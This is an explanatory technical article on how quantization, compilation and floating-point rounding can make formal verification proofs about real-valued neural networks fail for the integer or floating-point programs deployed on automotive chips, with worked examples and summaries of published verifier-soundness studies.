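# Verifying quantized and compiled neural networks as deployed on automotive hardware

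## How a trained network becomes integer code on a vehicle chip

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use neural networks to find vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in camera, radar and lidar data. A neural network is a long formula whose constants, the weights and biases, are learned from examples. Formal verification attempts to prove that this formula behaves acceptably for every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. However, the program that runs in the car differs from the formula in the proof. Engineers train the network on servers in floating-point arithmetic, and software tools then convert it to numbers with fewer bits, often 8-bit integers, and rebuild it for a particular chip. The conversion is meant to reduce the computation needed to run the network. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical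 Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out that a single pass through an image classifier can take more than a billion operations, and they give Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0 as an example of a vehicle computer built for 8-bit networks.

### What a layer computes and what a verifier proves

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The commonest kind multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result:

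y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(v) = max(v, 0)

A convolutional layer does much the same with a small set of weights that it slides across an image. One row of the matrix, with its bias, makes a neuron. The following neuron is small enough to check by hand, and later sections come back to it:

y = ReLU(0.5 x₁ − 0.3 x₂ + 0.1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

At the input (0.6, 0.4) it gives 0.3 − 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.28.

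In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score decides. A verifier is a tool that takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and tries to prove that every input meeting the input condition produces an output meeting the output condition. The standard example is robustness. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, define it for a test input x\* with label l\* and a radius r:

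for every x with ‖x − x\*‖∞ ≤ r, F(x) = l\*

Here F(x) is the class the network assigns to x, and the ∞-norm condition means that no coordinate of x differs from x\* by more than r. For a camera image, each pixel may independently get brighter or darker by up to r, and the class must stay the same.

Suppose the neuron's output is the score for "pedestrian" and the only rival class has a constant score of 0.25. Let x\* = (0.6, 0.4) and r = 0.02. The output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the lowest score in the square is 0.264, at the corner (0.58, 0.42). The margin, the amount by which the correct class beats its rival, is therefore at least 0.014 throughout the square, which proves that the neuron is robust for all of the infinitely many inputs in it.

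In a network with many layers, the worst-case input cannot be read off directly, so verifiers use solvers or approximations. A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false of the stated network and arithmetic. This guarantee does not extend to a different network or different arithmetic. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

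### From training to integers

Training changes the weights in very small steps, so engineers do it in floating point, where a number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, like scientific notation in base 2. The usual 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. After training, they export the network to a file, most commonly in ONNX, a format shared by many tools that lists the network's operations and weights. An inference compiler reads this file and produces code for the chip. NVIDIA (2026) describes the process in the vehicle-computer edition of the developer guide to TensorRT, its inference compiler.

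Somewhere along this path comes quantization, which replaces real or floating-point values by small integers that stand for them. Two constants fix the correspondence, the scale s and the zero point z:

q = round(r/s + z) and, going back, r = s(q − z)

The zero point is the integer that represents the real number 0. If q falls outside the range of the format (0 to 255 for an unsigned 8-bit integer), clamping replaces it with the nearest value in range.

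To choose the scales, engineers usually calibrate the trained network by running representative inputs through it and recording how large the values get. A scale large enough to avoid clamping the largest values also makes the rounding coarser. Alternatively, engineers can simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. NVIDIA reports that this generally preserves accuracy better but takes more time and requires the full training data. A scale may apply to a whole array of values, one channel, or a short block.

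Quantization conventions differ between tools. According to Huang and colleagues, PyTorch, a widely used training framework, usually converts weights to signed integers and the values passed between layers to unsigned ones. TensorRT has no zero point and uses the signed range −128 to 127 for both. An input of 0.6 from the range 0 to 1 becomes 153 under the PyTorch convention. With TensorRT and a scale of 1/127, it becomes 76, which represents 0.598.

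The arithmetic of a quantized layer follows from substituting r = s(q − z) into the layer's formula and solving for the output integer. Leaving out the bias, this gives

q_y = z_y + (s_w s_x / s_y) · Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x)

with subscripts w, x and y for weights, inputs and outputs. Everything under the sum is an integer. The chip adds the products in an accumulator, a register much wider than the inputs, often 32 bits: a product of a signed and an unsigned 8-bit number can reach 32,640 in size, and a 32-bit accumulator has room for more than 65,000 of those before it can overflow. The sum is then far too large for the next layer's 8-bit format. Requantization multiplies it by the factor in front of the sum, rounds, and clamps.

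### One neuron in full

For the example neuron, the weight scale is 0.5/127, so the larger weight maps to 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer. The input scale is 1/255, and the output scale is 0.6/255 because 0.6 is the largest output the neuron can produce. All zero points are 0.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize the weights | 0.5 ÷ (0.5/127) and −0.3 ÷ (0.5/127) = −76.2 | 127 and −76 |
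| Quantize the bias | 0.1 ÷ (0.5/127 × 1/255) | 6477 |
| Quantize the input (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 × 255 and 0.4 × 255 | 153 and 102 |
| Accumulate | 127 × 153 − 76 × 102 + 6477 | 18156 |
| Rescale | 18156 ÷ 152.4 | 119.13 |
| Round and clamp to 0–255 | | 119 |
| Read the output back | 119 × 0.6/255 | 0.28 |

The divisor 152.4 is the output scale divided by the product of the weight and input scales. ReLU has no separate row because clamping at 0 has the same effect. For example, at the input (0, 1) the accumulator holds −12903, so the output is 0.

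The result matches the real-valued 0.28 exactly, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The integer −76 represents −0.2992 rather than −0.3, so the accumulator's 18156 represents about 0.2803, and rounding 119.13 down to 119 removes the excess. The errors don't cancel at the input (1, 1), where the original formula gives 0.3. The integer version accumulates 19482, rescales it to 127.83, rounds to 128, and returns 0.3012.

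Other definitions of a quantized layer would change these numbers, so calling a network "8-bit" does not fully specify its arithmetic. Huang and colleagues add the bias after rescaling, in units of the output scale, where 0.1 corresponds to 42.5 and must also be rounded. Henzinger and colleagues rescale by shifting bits, which divides by a power of two and rounds down, so this method cannot divide by 152.4.

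### Compilation and execution

The file that goes into the TensorRT compiler contains ordinary floating-point layers, not the integer calculation in the table above. Between the layers are pairs of operations that mark where values should pass through the 8-bit format. Each pair is a quantize step followed immediately by a dequantize step. TensorRT's developer guide lists ready-made integer operators, such as ONNX's quantized convolution, among those that cause an import error. The compiler derives the integer layers itself. It moves the quantize steps as early as possible and the dequantize steps as late as possible, then merges them with the layers in between.

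Some of these moves are exact. Taking the maximum of several values and then quantizing gives the same integer as quantizing first, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. This isn't true of averaging, so the compiler instead fuses an averaging layer with the steps on either side of it. NVIDIA advises leaving a convolution's output in higher precision when it feeds a sensitive activation function, so a network that its engineers describe as 8-bit may well mix 8-bit integers with higher-precision values.

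The compiler also fuses layers. Batch normalization, a layer that shifts and rescales values, uses fixed constants after training, so the compiler can fold it into the weights and biases of the layer before. The clamp applies ReLU, as in the example. A single kernel, a routine that runs on the accelerator, then computes three or four layers.

For most layers, TensorRT has several kernels, which it times on the chip to find and keep the fastest. Timings vary with clock speed and the chip's other work, so two builds from the same file can contain different kernels. Different kernels may add floating-point numbers in a different order, which can change the result because each addition rounds. NVIDIA's example of a permitted change is rewriting a·s + b·s as (a + b)·s, which is exactly equivalent for real numbers but only approximately so in floating point. NVIDIA tells users that results "will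 not be bitwise identical" to those of the training framework.

The compiler also plans memory use, assigning the same block to intermediate results that are never needed at the same time. It may eliminate any intermediate value not marked as an output, so the program in the car may have no value to compare with a given layer's output in the proof.

The compiler produces a binary file, which NVIDIA calls a plan. A runtime library in the vehicle loads this file and launches its kernels in order for each new camera frame. By default, the file works only with the compiler version and GPU model used to build it. The rule is stricter for the safety runtime, the library meant for safety-related functions. NVIDIA (2026), in the July release notes for the vehicle edition, requires customers to rebuild every safety engine when they upgrade. Evidence about one build does not automatically apply to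 the next. Other makers use a similar process. Qualcomm's *Auto Platform Overview* recommends that developers for its vehicle platforms convert the model, generate a "serialized context binary" from it in advance, and run that binary.

### Four versions of one network

By the end of this process, at least four functions share the same name. The table gives the example neuron's output at (1, 1) for each.

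| Version | Arithmetic | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued network | exact real numbers | 0.3 |
| Floating-point network | FP32, rounding after each operation | 0.3 to about seven digits |
| Integer network | exact integer operations, including rounding and clamping | 128, standing for 0.3012 |
| Deployed network | whatever the compiled program, its runtime and the chip do | 128, if every tool and the chip did as intended |

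Henzinger and colleagues treat the real-valued, floating-point and integer versions as separate interpretations of one network, and hold that a verification problem is incomplete until it is tied to one of them. The deployed network needs its own row because it consists of a binary file and a chip, with no formula that defines it.

Published proofs typically concern the real-valued network because it is easier to verify. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which linear programming, a mature method for optimizing over linear constraints, handles well. Rounding turns each slope into a staircase with very many steps, and verifying floating-point arithmetic bit by bit is extremely slow. Most verifiers therefore rely on the assumption that the floating-point network is close enough to the real-valued one for the difference not to matter. Henzinger and colleagues reject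 the corresponding assumption for quantized networks, because verifying only the real-valued or floating-point version gives no formal guarantee about the integer version.

In the earlier robustness proof, the inputs ranged over a square around (0.6, 0.4). After quantization, each input can take only 11 integer values, so the square's infinitely many points become 121 cases. The lowest score occurs at (148, 107), where the integer neuron returns 112, which represents 0.2635. This is still above the rival's 0.25, so the robustness property holds in this example. But it is below 0.264, the minimum score proved for the real-valued network, so that bound is false for the integer network.

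### Number formats on current vehicle chips

Vehicle chips now support small number formats besides the 8-bit integer, INT8. NVIDIA's current vehicle computer is DRIVE AGX Thor, and NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* lists BYD, Volvo Cars and Xiaomi among the carmakers building on it. NVIDIA's release notes for Thor list INT8, FP32, three intermediate floating-point formats (TF32, FP16 and BF16) and two very small ones, FP8 and NVFP4, which are new in the safety runtime. FP8 and NVFP4 may hold weights and values inside the network but not its inputs or outputs, so an outside observer does not see the conversions. The incentive to use these formats is throughput. NVIDIA rates Thor at up to 1,000 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 2,000 in 4-bit floating point, compared with 254 in INT8 for its predecessor, Orin.

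FP8, in the variant that TensorRT supports, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and covers −448 to 448. The 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit and covers −6 to 6; its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Floating-point formats crowd their values near zero, where most weights lie, and are sparse near the ends of the range. Here is the example's weight of −0.3 in four formats, each with the scale that puts the other weight, 0.5, at the top of the range:

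| Format | Stored value | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −76 | −0.2992 |
| FP8 | −256 | −0.2857 |
| INT4 | −4 | −0.2857 |
| 4-bit floating point | −4 | −0.3333 |

For this weight, FP8 does no better than a 4-bit integer. With the 4-bit floating-point weight, the score at the corner (0.58, 0.42) is 0.29 − 0.14 + 0.1 = 0.25, which equals the rival's score, so the margin of 0.014 is lost even before the chip rounds any inputs.

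NVFP4 groups values into blocks of 16 that share a scale. For values passed between layers, the chip computes this scale during inference from the largest value in the block. The scale therefore depends on the input, whereas the formulas given earlier treat s as a constant, as do Huang and colleagues. A verifier has to model how the scale is computed as well as how it is used.

AMD has taken a related approach with its Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, a chip family aimed at driver assistance. AMD's 2025 automotive brief lists FP8, FP16, MX6 and MX9. In the MX formats, which AMD calls shared-exponent types, a group of numbers shares one exponent. The chips still support INT8, but AMD's product page rates the largest devices at 184 trillion operations per second in dense INT8 and 369 trillion in MX6. Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator supports INT4, INT8, INT16 and FP16, according to Qualcomm's *AI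 hardware cores/accelerators*, though that page describes a development kit, not a vehicle chip. Texas Instruments' *TDA54x Jacinto Processors* (2025), an advance data sheet for an automotive processor, advertises up to 400 trillion operations per second but does not specify the number format, which matters more to a verifier than the speed.

### The two standards

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covering hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts and extends ISO 26262 for AI elements, including confidence in the tools that produce them. It also adapts and extends ISO 21448, which deals with functions that fall short even when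 nothing is broken. According to ISO, the document covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and it is already listed for revision. Chip makers often quote ASIL D, but the rating may apply to only part of a chip. AMD's brief applies it to the general-purpose and real-time processors running in lock-step (two cores doing the same work and comparing results), not to the AI engines that would execute the network.

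## How proofs about real-valued networks fail after deployment

A property proved for the real-valued network can fail to hold for the program in the vehicle for three reasons. First, quantization changes the function that the verifier analyzed. Second, even if the function is the intended one, rounding makes floating-point results depend on the number format and the order of the additions. Third, most verifiers also compute in floating point, so their own rounding can make a proof wrong before deployment. These problems need different remedies. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic, for example, solves only the third.

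### Quantization changes the function

After 8-bit quantization, the example neuron still gave the right class throughout the square, but its lowest score fell below the proved minimum. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that quantization can also change the class, and that adding bits sometimes makes things worse. In the paper's scheme, numbers with one, two or three fractional bits are multiples of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, respectively. The chip drops any remainder after each weighted sum.

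Their example network contains a chain of three neurons. One neuron halves the input, the next subtracts the result from 1, and the output neuron multiplies by 3/2. A single fractional bit can store all of these constants exactly, so errors come only from the dropped remainders. For an input of 3/2, the chain gives:

| Fractional bits | After halving | After subtracting from 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
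| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Exact arithmetic | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With one bit, 3/4 drops to 1/2, and because this value is subtracted, the error makes the result larger. With two bits, the error comes in the last step, where 3/8 drops to 1/4. If a rival class has a score of 0.3, the real-valued network and the one-bit and three-bit versions all pick the right class, but the two-bit version picks the rival because 1/4 is less than 0.3.

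Giacobbe and colleagues add a rival output neuron and report the same pattern over a whole region of inputs. For inputs within 1 of 3/2, only the two-bit network has an attack, which is an input in the allowed range that changes the class. For inputs within 2 of 9/2, only the two-bit network is robust. Rounding to the nearest value instead of dropping remainders doesn't help, since 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

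Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often a trained network behaves this way. They took an 890-neuron classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they checked whether changing every pixel by at most one gray level (two for the last 100 images) could alter the predicted class. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier, for the real-valued network and their own method, which models the integer operations exactly, for the quantized ones. Every run finished for 244 of the images.

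| Bits | Same verdict for both networks | Only the real-valued network robust | Only the integer network robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A robustness proof for the real-valued network gives false assurance when the integer network is not robust. This happened for 61 of the 244 images at 6 bits, seven at 8 bits and one at 10 bits. Some of these cases reflect lost accuracy, because an image that the integer network misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as not robust. The 6-bit network classified 73.4% of the images correctly and the 8-bit network 92.2%, compared with 94.7% for the floating-point network, so some of the seven images at 8 bits may also have been misclassified without perturbation.

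Using more bits did not always make the trained network more robust either. Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. A fifth of the attacks found on the real-valued network failed on the 9-bit and 10-bit versions. Attacking the integer network directly cannot fully replace proof, because a standard gradient-based search missed existing attacks on 1.6% of the images at 7 bits.

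Quantization can affect fairness as well as robustness. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated a limit on how much the prediction could change if only the student's recorded gender changed. The limit rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, but the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so test error alone would not have revealed the difference.

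These percentages are weak evidence about a vehicle network, because the classifier is tiny by automotive standards and dropping remainders is cruder than the calibrated scaling and rounding described earlier. But the example does show that a proof about the real-valued network, or about the same network at a different bit width, does not by itself imply anything about the integer network.

### Rounding inside the verifier

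Many complete verifiers, including MIPVerify, translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver that computes in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify on networks whose output depended on ω + 1 − ω, where ω is a very large number. The exact answer is 1. In double precision, the usual 64-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to such a large number has no effect, so the answer is 0 if the solver adds in that order.

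Zombori and colleagues tried values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70 with three solvers. Every time, MIPVerify wrongly reported that a small network had no counterexample. They also tested a modified MNIST classifier for which every test image had a counterexample within the radius. The correct error rate under attack was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the unmodified classifier.

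The order of addition depends on the solver's internal heuristics, which are often proprietary, so choosing a safe order is not a practical fix. Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by a tiny relative amount. With changes of up to one part in a billion, the classifier's accuracy stayed the same, and MIPVerify gave the right verdict for 98.3% of the images on a network that still contained the fault. They offer this only as a defense against this particular cancellation and expect that other numerical failures are possible. In preliminary tests, they got wrong answers from three of four other verifiers, in one case after slightly adjusting the network.

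Those networks were deliberately built to cause problems, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also found false robustness claims for networks whose weights came from a standard method of robust training. They started with 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images (small color photographs) for which MIPVerify had proved the networks robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. At that point the smallest margin in the region is close to zero, so a tiny numerical error can change the class. They then searched the region for an input that a real implementation would misclassify.

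The search covered five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, on CPUs and on a GPU. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and the least affected implementation accounted for eight. Rounding in both MIPVerify and PyTorch contributed to these failures.

False claims were harder to get from CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates the range of a network's outputs and so leaves some room for rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard got false claims from it only by choosing the network's weights themselves. They also consider verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, but reject this informal allowance because nothing guarantees that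 it exceeds the numerical error.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, so a verifier is wrong if it reports a proof of a property that one of these counterexamples violates. The paper trains the networks to misclassify those inputs but classify most others correctly, so that standard attacks will not find the counterexamples.

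The annual verification competition has adopted the idea as a benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the benchmark has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. The benchmark appears again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It is a useful check on a verifier's reasoning, but a good result does not show that a proof will hold when the network runs with a different number format or order of operations.

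### Rounding when the network runs

Even a verifier with no numerical faults can prove a property that the deployed network does not have. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the real-valued network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the network as executed in a particular environment, which includes the number format, rounding mode, hardware and order of operations.

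Let D be the input region and f(x) the real-valued network's margin over a rival class. Let r(x; E) be the set of margins that the deployed network can produce for x in environment E. This set has more than one member if the order of additions varies between runs. The two statements to prove are then:

theoretical: for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0

practical: for every x in D that the format can represent, and every z in r(x; E), z ≥ 0

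Floating-point arithmetic differs from real arithmetic even in simple sums. Double precision has 53 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53 but only even numbers just above that. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and by default it rounds to 2^53. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so 2^24 + 1 likewise rounds to 2^24.

| Calculation, from left to right | FP32 | Double precision | Exact arithmetic |
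|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows the effect of precision, and the other two show the effect of order. The hardware follows the floating-point standard in every case, so none of these results is a malfunction. In FP16, which has 11 significant bits, adding 1 to 2,048 already has no effect.

Theoretically sound verifiers often use interval arithmetic. They carry a lower and an upper bound through the network, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at each addition. Szász and colleagues examine what this achieves in the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers.

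Their Proposition 6.1 shows that the verifier's interval contains the exact sum, whatever order of addition the verifier uses. If the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest floating-point result, its lower bound also holds for every result the deployed network can produce. Likewise, its upper bound holds for every such result if it uses the order that gives the largest. So if the deployed program always adds in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order and number format is practically sound for the sum.

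Proposition 6.2 shows that a verifier's bounds can exclude the deployed program's result if the verifier adds numbers in an arbitrary order. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1 and 2^53. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly 2^53 + 2, the correct real-valued sum, so both of its bounds equal that number. A deployed program that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^53, which is below the verifier's lower bound.

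Two simple rules, adding in decreasing order and adding in decreasing order of absolute value, do not always give the smallest result (Proposition 6.3). For example, take 2^53 and three copies of 1.25. In decreasing order, each 1.25 rounds up to 2, so the result is 2^53 + 6. In increasing order, the three small numbers first add up to 3.75, and the result rounds to 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding an order that gives an extreme result is NP-hard in general, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

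More elaborate methods have the same problem. Some verifiers track linear formulas instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of constants these reduce to interval arithmetic. Others widen each interval to allow for rounding, but this can still fail for the sum of nine ones and 2^53. If the verifier adds the ones first, its lower bound stays above 2^53, while a program that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones individually returns 2^53.

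Despite these propositions, practical soundness may still be possible when the order of summation is unknown. Classical error analysis uses the number of terms and their total size to bound the rounding error of a sum in any order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) builds a certification method on this bound. For 1, 1 and 2^53, the bound allows for an error of about 3, which covers the result that interval arithmetic missed. However, a verifier that uses the bound must allow for errors that may never occur.

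Szász and colleagues also tested eight existing verifiers on versions of an MNIST classifier whose predictions changed whenever a particular sum gave an unexpected result. Two versions were sensitive to precision, with one changing its predictions in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit. Three were sensitive to the order of addition, with increasing difficulty. In the hardest of these, the sum consisted of 512 ones followed by a very large number and its negative. Added from left to right, these give 512. If the large number comes first or second and its negative last, they give 0.

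The changes had large effects in real software. Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised one network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

The table shows whether each verifier detected the problem on the first 100 test images. For the precision problem, each verifier checked the version of the network that misbehaved in the format the verifier did not use.

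| Verifiers | Precision | Easy order case | Harder order case | Hardest order case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

Every verifier missed the precision case and the hardest order case. In the easy order case, interval arithmetic in the usual left-to-right order already covers all possible results. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder order case to luck, such as wider intervals or an unusual order inside the verifier, because the propositions show that these methods offer no guarantee.

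DeepPoly, DeepZ and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN all gave the right answer on Zombori and colleagues' network, which exploits errors inside the solver, but they failed here. This confirms that fixing the verifier's arithmetic does not remove the gap between the real-valued and deployed networks.

The hardest order case did not cause wrong predictions in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover it, because listing every order that a complex environment might use is very hard. The precision failure is easier to avoid in practice, provided the engineer knows the deployed format and the verifier models it.

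The order of floating-point additions is harder to know on vehicle hardware because TensorRT may choose different kernels each time it builds a network. A verifier that follows one build's order may therefore not cover the next. Integer sums give the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, which is partly why Jia and Rinard recommend quantization. However, an "8-bit" vehicle network often includes floating-point layers too, so quantization can change the function the network computes without eliminating order-dependent rounding.

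### Networks that nobody tampered with

Quantization can invalidate a proof even when nobody has tampered with the network, as Giacobbe et al. showed with an ordinary MNIST classifier. The evidence on floating-point rounding is less clear, because Zombori et al. and Szász et al. designed their networks to fail, and Jia and Rinard moved their images to the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray asked whether rounding also invalidates proofs about ordinary test images.

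He examined a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. An image passes if its margin over every rival class exceeds L times the radius. The certifier uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It also overestimates the network's sensitivity, possibly by enough to offset the deployed network's rounding errors.

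Murray first searched for counterexamples of any kind to the robustness certificates, starting from test images and moving to the boundary between two classes. He found them for all three trained networks he tried, and stopped at 30 per network. The certified radii were tiny in FP32, between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In FP16 they were thousands of times larger, up to about 9 × 10^−3, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by about two gray levels.

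He then asked the more practical question of whether a certified test image has another 8-bit image within the standard radius that the FP32 network classifies differently. He searched around every certified test image for the three networks and repeated the search on versions with altered biases.

| Dataset | Standard radius | Certificates refuted, original network | Certificates refuted, altered biases |
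|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The altered networks add a constant of a million or more in one layer and subtract it in the next. In real arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. In floating point, the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the constant is subtracted. Near one million, neighboring FP32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to the example neuron's lowest score of 0.264 and subtracting it again gives 0.25, which equals the rival's score and leaves no margin. Without the constant, FP32 rounding changes the score by less than a millionth.

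Testing would not easily reveal the alteration. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The certifier cannot distinguish the two networks because biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. This matters when, as Jia and Rinard suggest, someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

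The original networks plausibly gave a null result because their rounding errors are tiny and most images pass easily. A certificate is refuted only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed both the slack with which the original image passed and the certifier's overestimate of the change in margin. Murray concludes that the certifier is sound in practice for these networks, inputs and radii, but only because of a property that the certifier never checks.

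The search found no counterexamples in the original networks, but some may still exist. For each image, it made five gradient-guided attempts of 200 steps, which can miss counterexamples. The same search found hundreds in the altered networks, so it would probably have found some in the originals if they were common there, but it cannot rule out rare ones. The counts for the altered networks are minimums because the search may have missed counterexamples there too.

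The result also covers only three fully connected networks, run in FP32 with every operation rounded according to the standard, and a certifier that leaves plenty of slack. A complete verifier leaves no slack, so dimming the images was enough to make MIPVerify produce false claims. A vehicle network that runs partly in FP16 or FP8 has much larger rounding errors than the networks Murray searched.

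## Writing down exactly what the deployed network computes

No formula defines the deployed network, so engineers need to write a reference definition, a short program that should return the same bits as the chip for every input. The program uses exact integer arithmetic wherever the chip uses integers. The verifier analyzes this program, and tests check whether its outputs match the chip's.

### How much detail is enough

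*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of description for networks in aircraft. SL0 is plain mathematics. SL1 adds the number formats and the result of each operation that goes out of range, such as 127 + 1 in INT8. SL2 fixes the order of all scalar operations and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential. SL3 adds the hardware, including the rounding mode and whether the chip merges a multiplication and an addition into one step. The compiler also matters at SL3 because a value can lose digits when it moves from a wide register to memory.

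A floating-point layer needs everything down to SL3, but an integer layer needs less. The order of an integer layer's additions has no effect unless the accumulator overflows, so the difficult part is requantization.

Valot and colleagues let the trained and deployed outputs differ by up to some ε, provided that the trained network passed its acceptance test by a large enough margin. They reject copying the training framework's exact behavior because doing so takes a lot of work and covers only one version of the framework. Their approach suits metrics such as average error on a test set, but a robustness proof requires either a bit-exact definition or a proved error bound. The reference definition copies the chip's behavior rather than the training framework's, so it goes out of date only when there is a new build.

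### What to record

The description starts from one frozen build, with its compiler version, options, chip model and binary file. The network file alone does not determine the arithmetic. In the converter covered by Qualcomm's *QAIRT Quantization Specification*, a separate file can override the model's quantization constants, and any value without such constants becomes FP16. If the chip has no kernel for the requested format, the converter looks for a higher precision. An upgrade may also change the arithmetic even if the file and settings stay the same. According to Qualcomm's *QAIRT 2.33.0 Partner Release Notes*, from version 2.35 onward an older precision setting has no effect, and the accelerator always uses FP16 for floating-point operations on chips that support them.

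The engineer then writes each kernel as a function from stored integers to stored integers. The following items determine its result.

| Item | What to record | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Scales and zero points | Every value, per tensor, channel or block | 0.5/127, 1/255, 0.6/255; zero points 0 |
| Weights and bias | The final integers in the build | 127, −76 and 6477 |
| Place of the bias | Before or after rescaling, and its format | In the accumulator |
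| Accumulator | Width and behavior on overflow | 32 bits; values from −12903 to 38862 |
| Requantization factor | Floating-point number, or integer multiplier and shift | 1/152.4 |
| Rounding | Direction, ties, and when the zero point enters | Nearest; ties still open |
| Clamping | Both limits, including the effect of ReLU | 0 and 255 |
| Fused layers | Which layers share a kernel and where it rounds | Weighted sum and ReLU |
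| Floating-point layers | Format, order of operations, approximations | None |
| Input preprocessing | Color order, resizing, normalization, quantization | Multiply by 255 and round |
| Final decision | The winner when two scores are equal | Still open |

Small differences between tools' conventions can cause errors here. Qualcomm's converter stores the zero point as an "offset" with the opposite sign, so a zero point of 128 becomes −128. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* limits weights to −127 to 127, while TensorRT's range starts at −128.

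Real software has mishandled the bias. ONNX defines quantized convolution as *QLinearConv*, which requires the bias scale to equal the input scale times the weight scale so that a kernel can add the integer bias directly to the accumulator. Earlier versions of ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine for running ONNX files, checked only that the bias was a 32-bit integer before fusing convolutions, so they could apply the wrong scale to it. The 2026 correction, *fix(quantization): validate bias scale in QDQ Conv → QLinearConv fusion*, checks the scale but still accepts a mismatch of up to 1%, which could move the example neuron's output by about 0.4 of a step before rounding.

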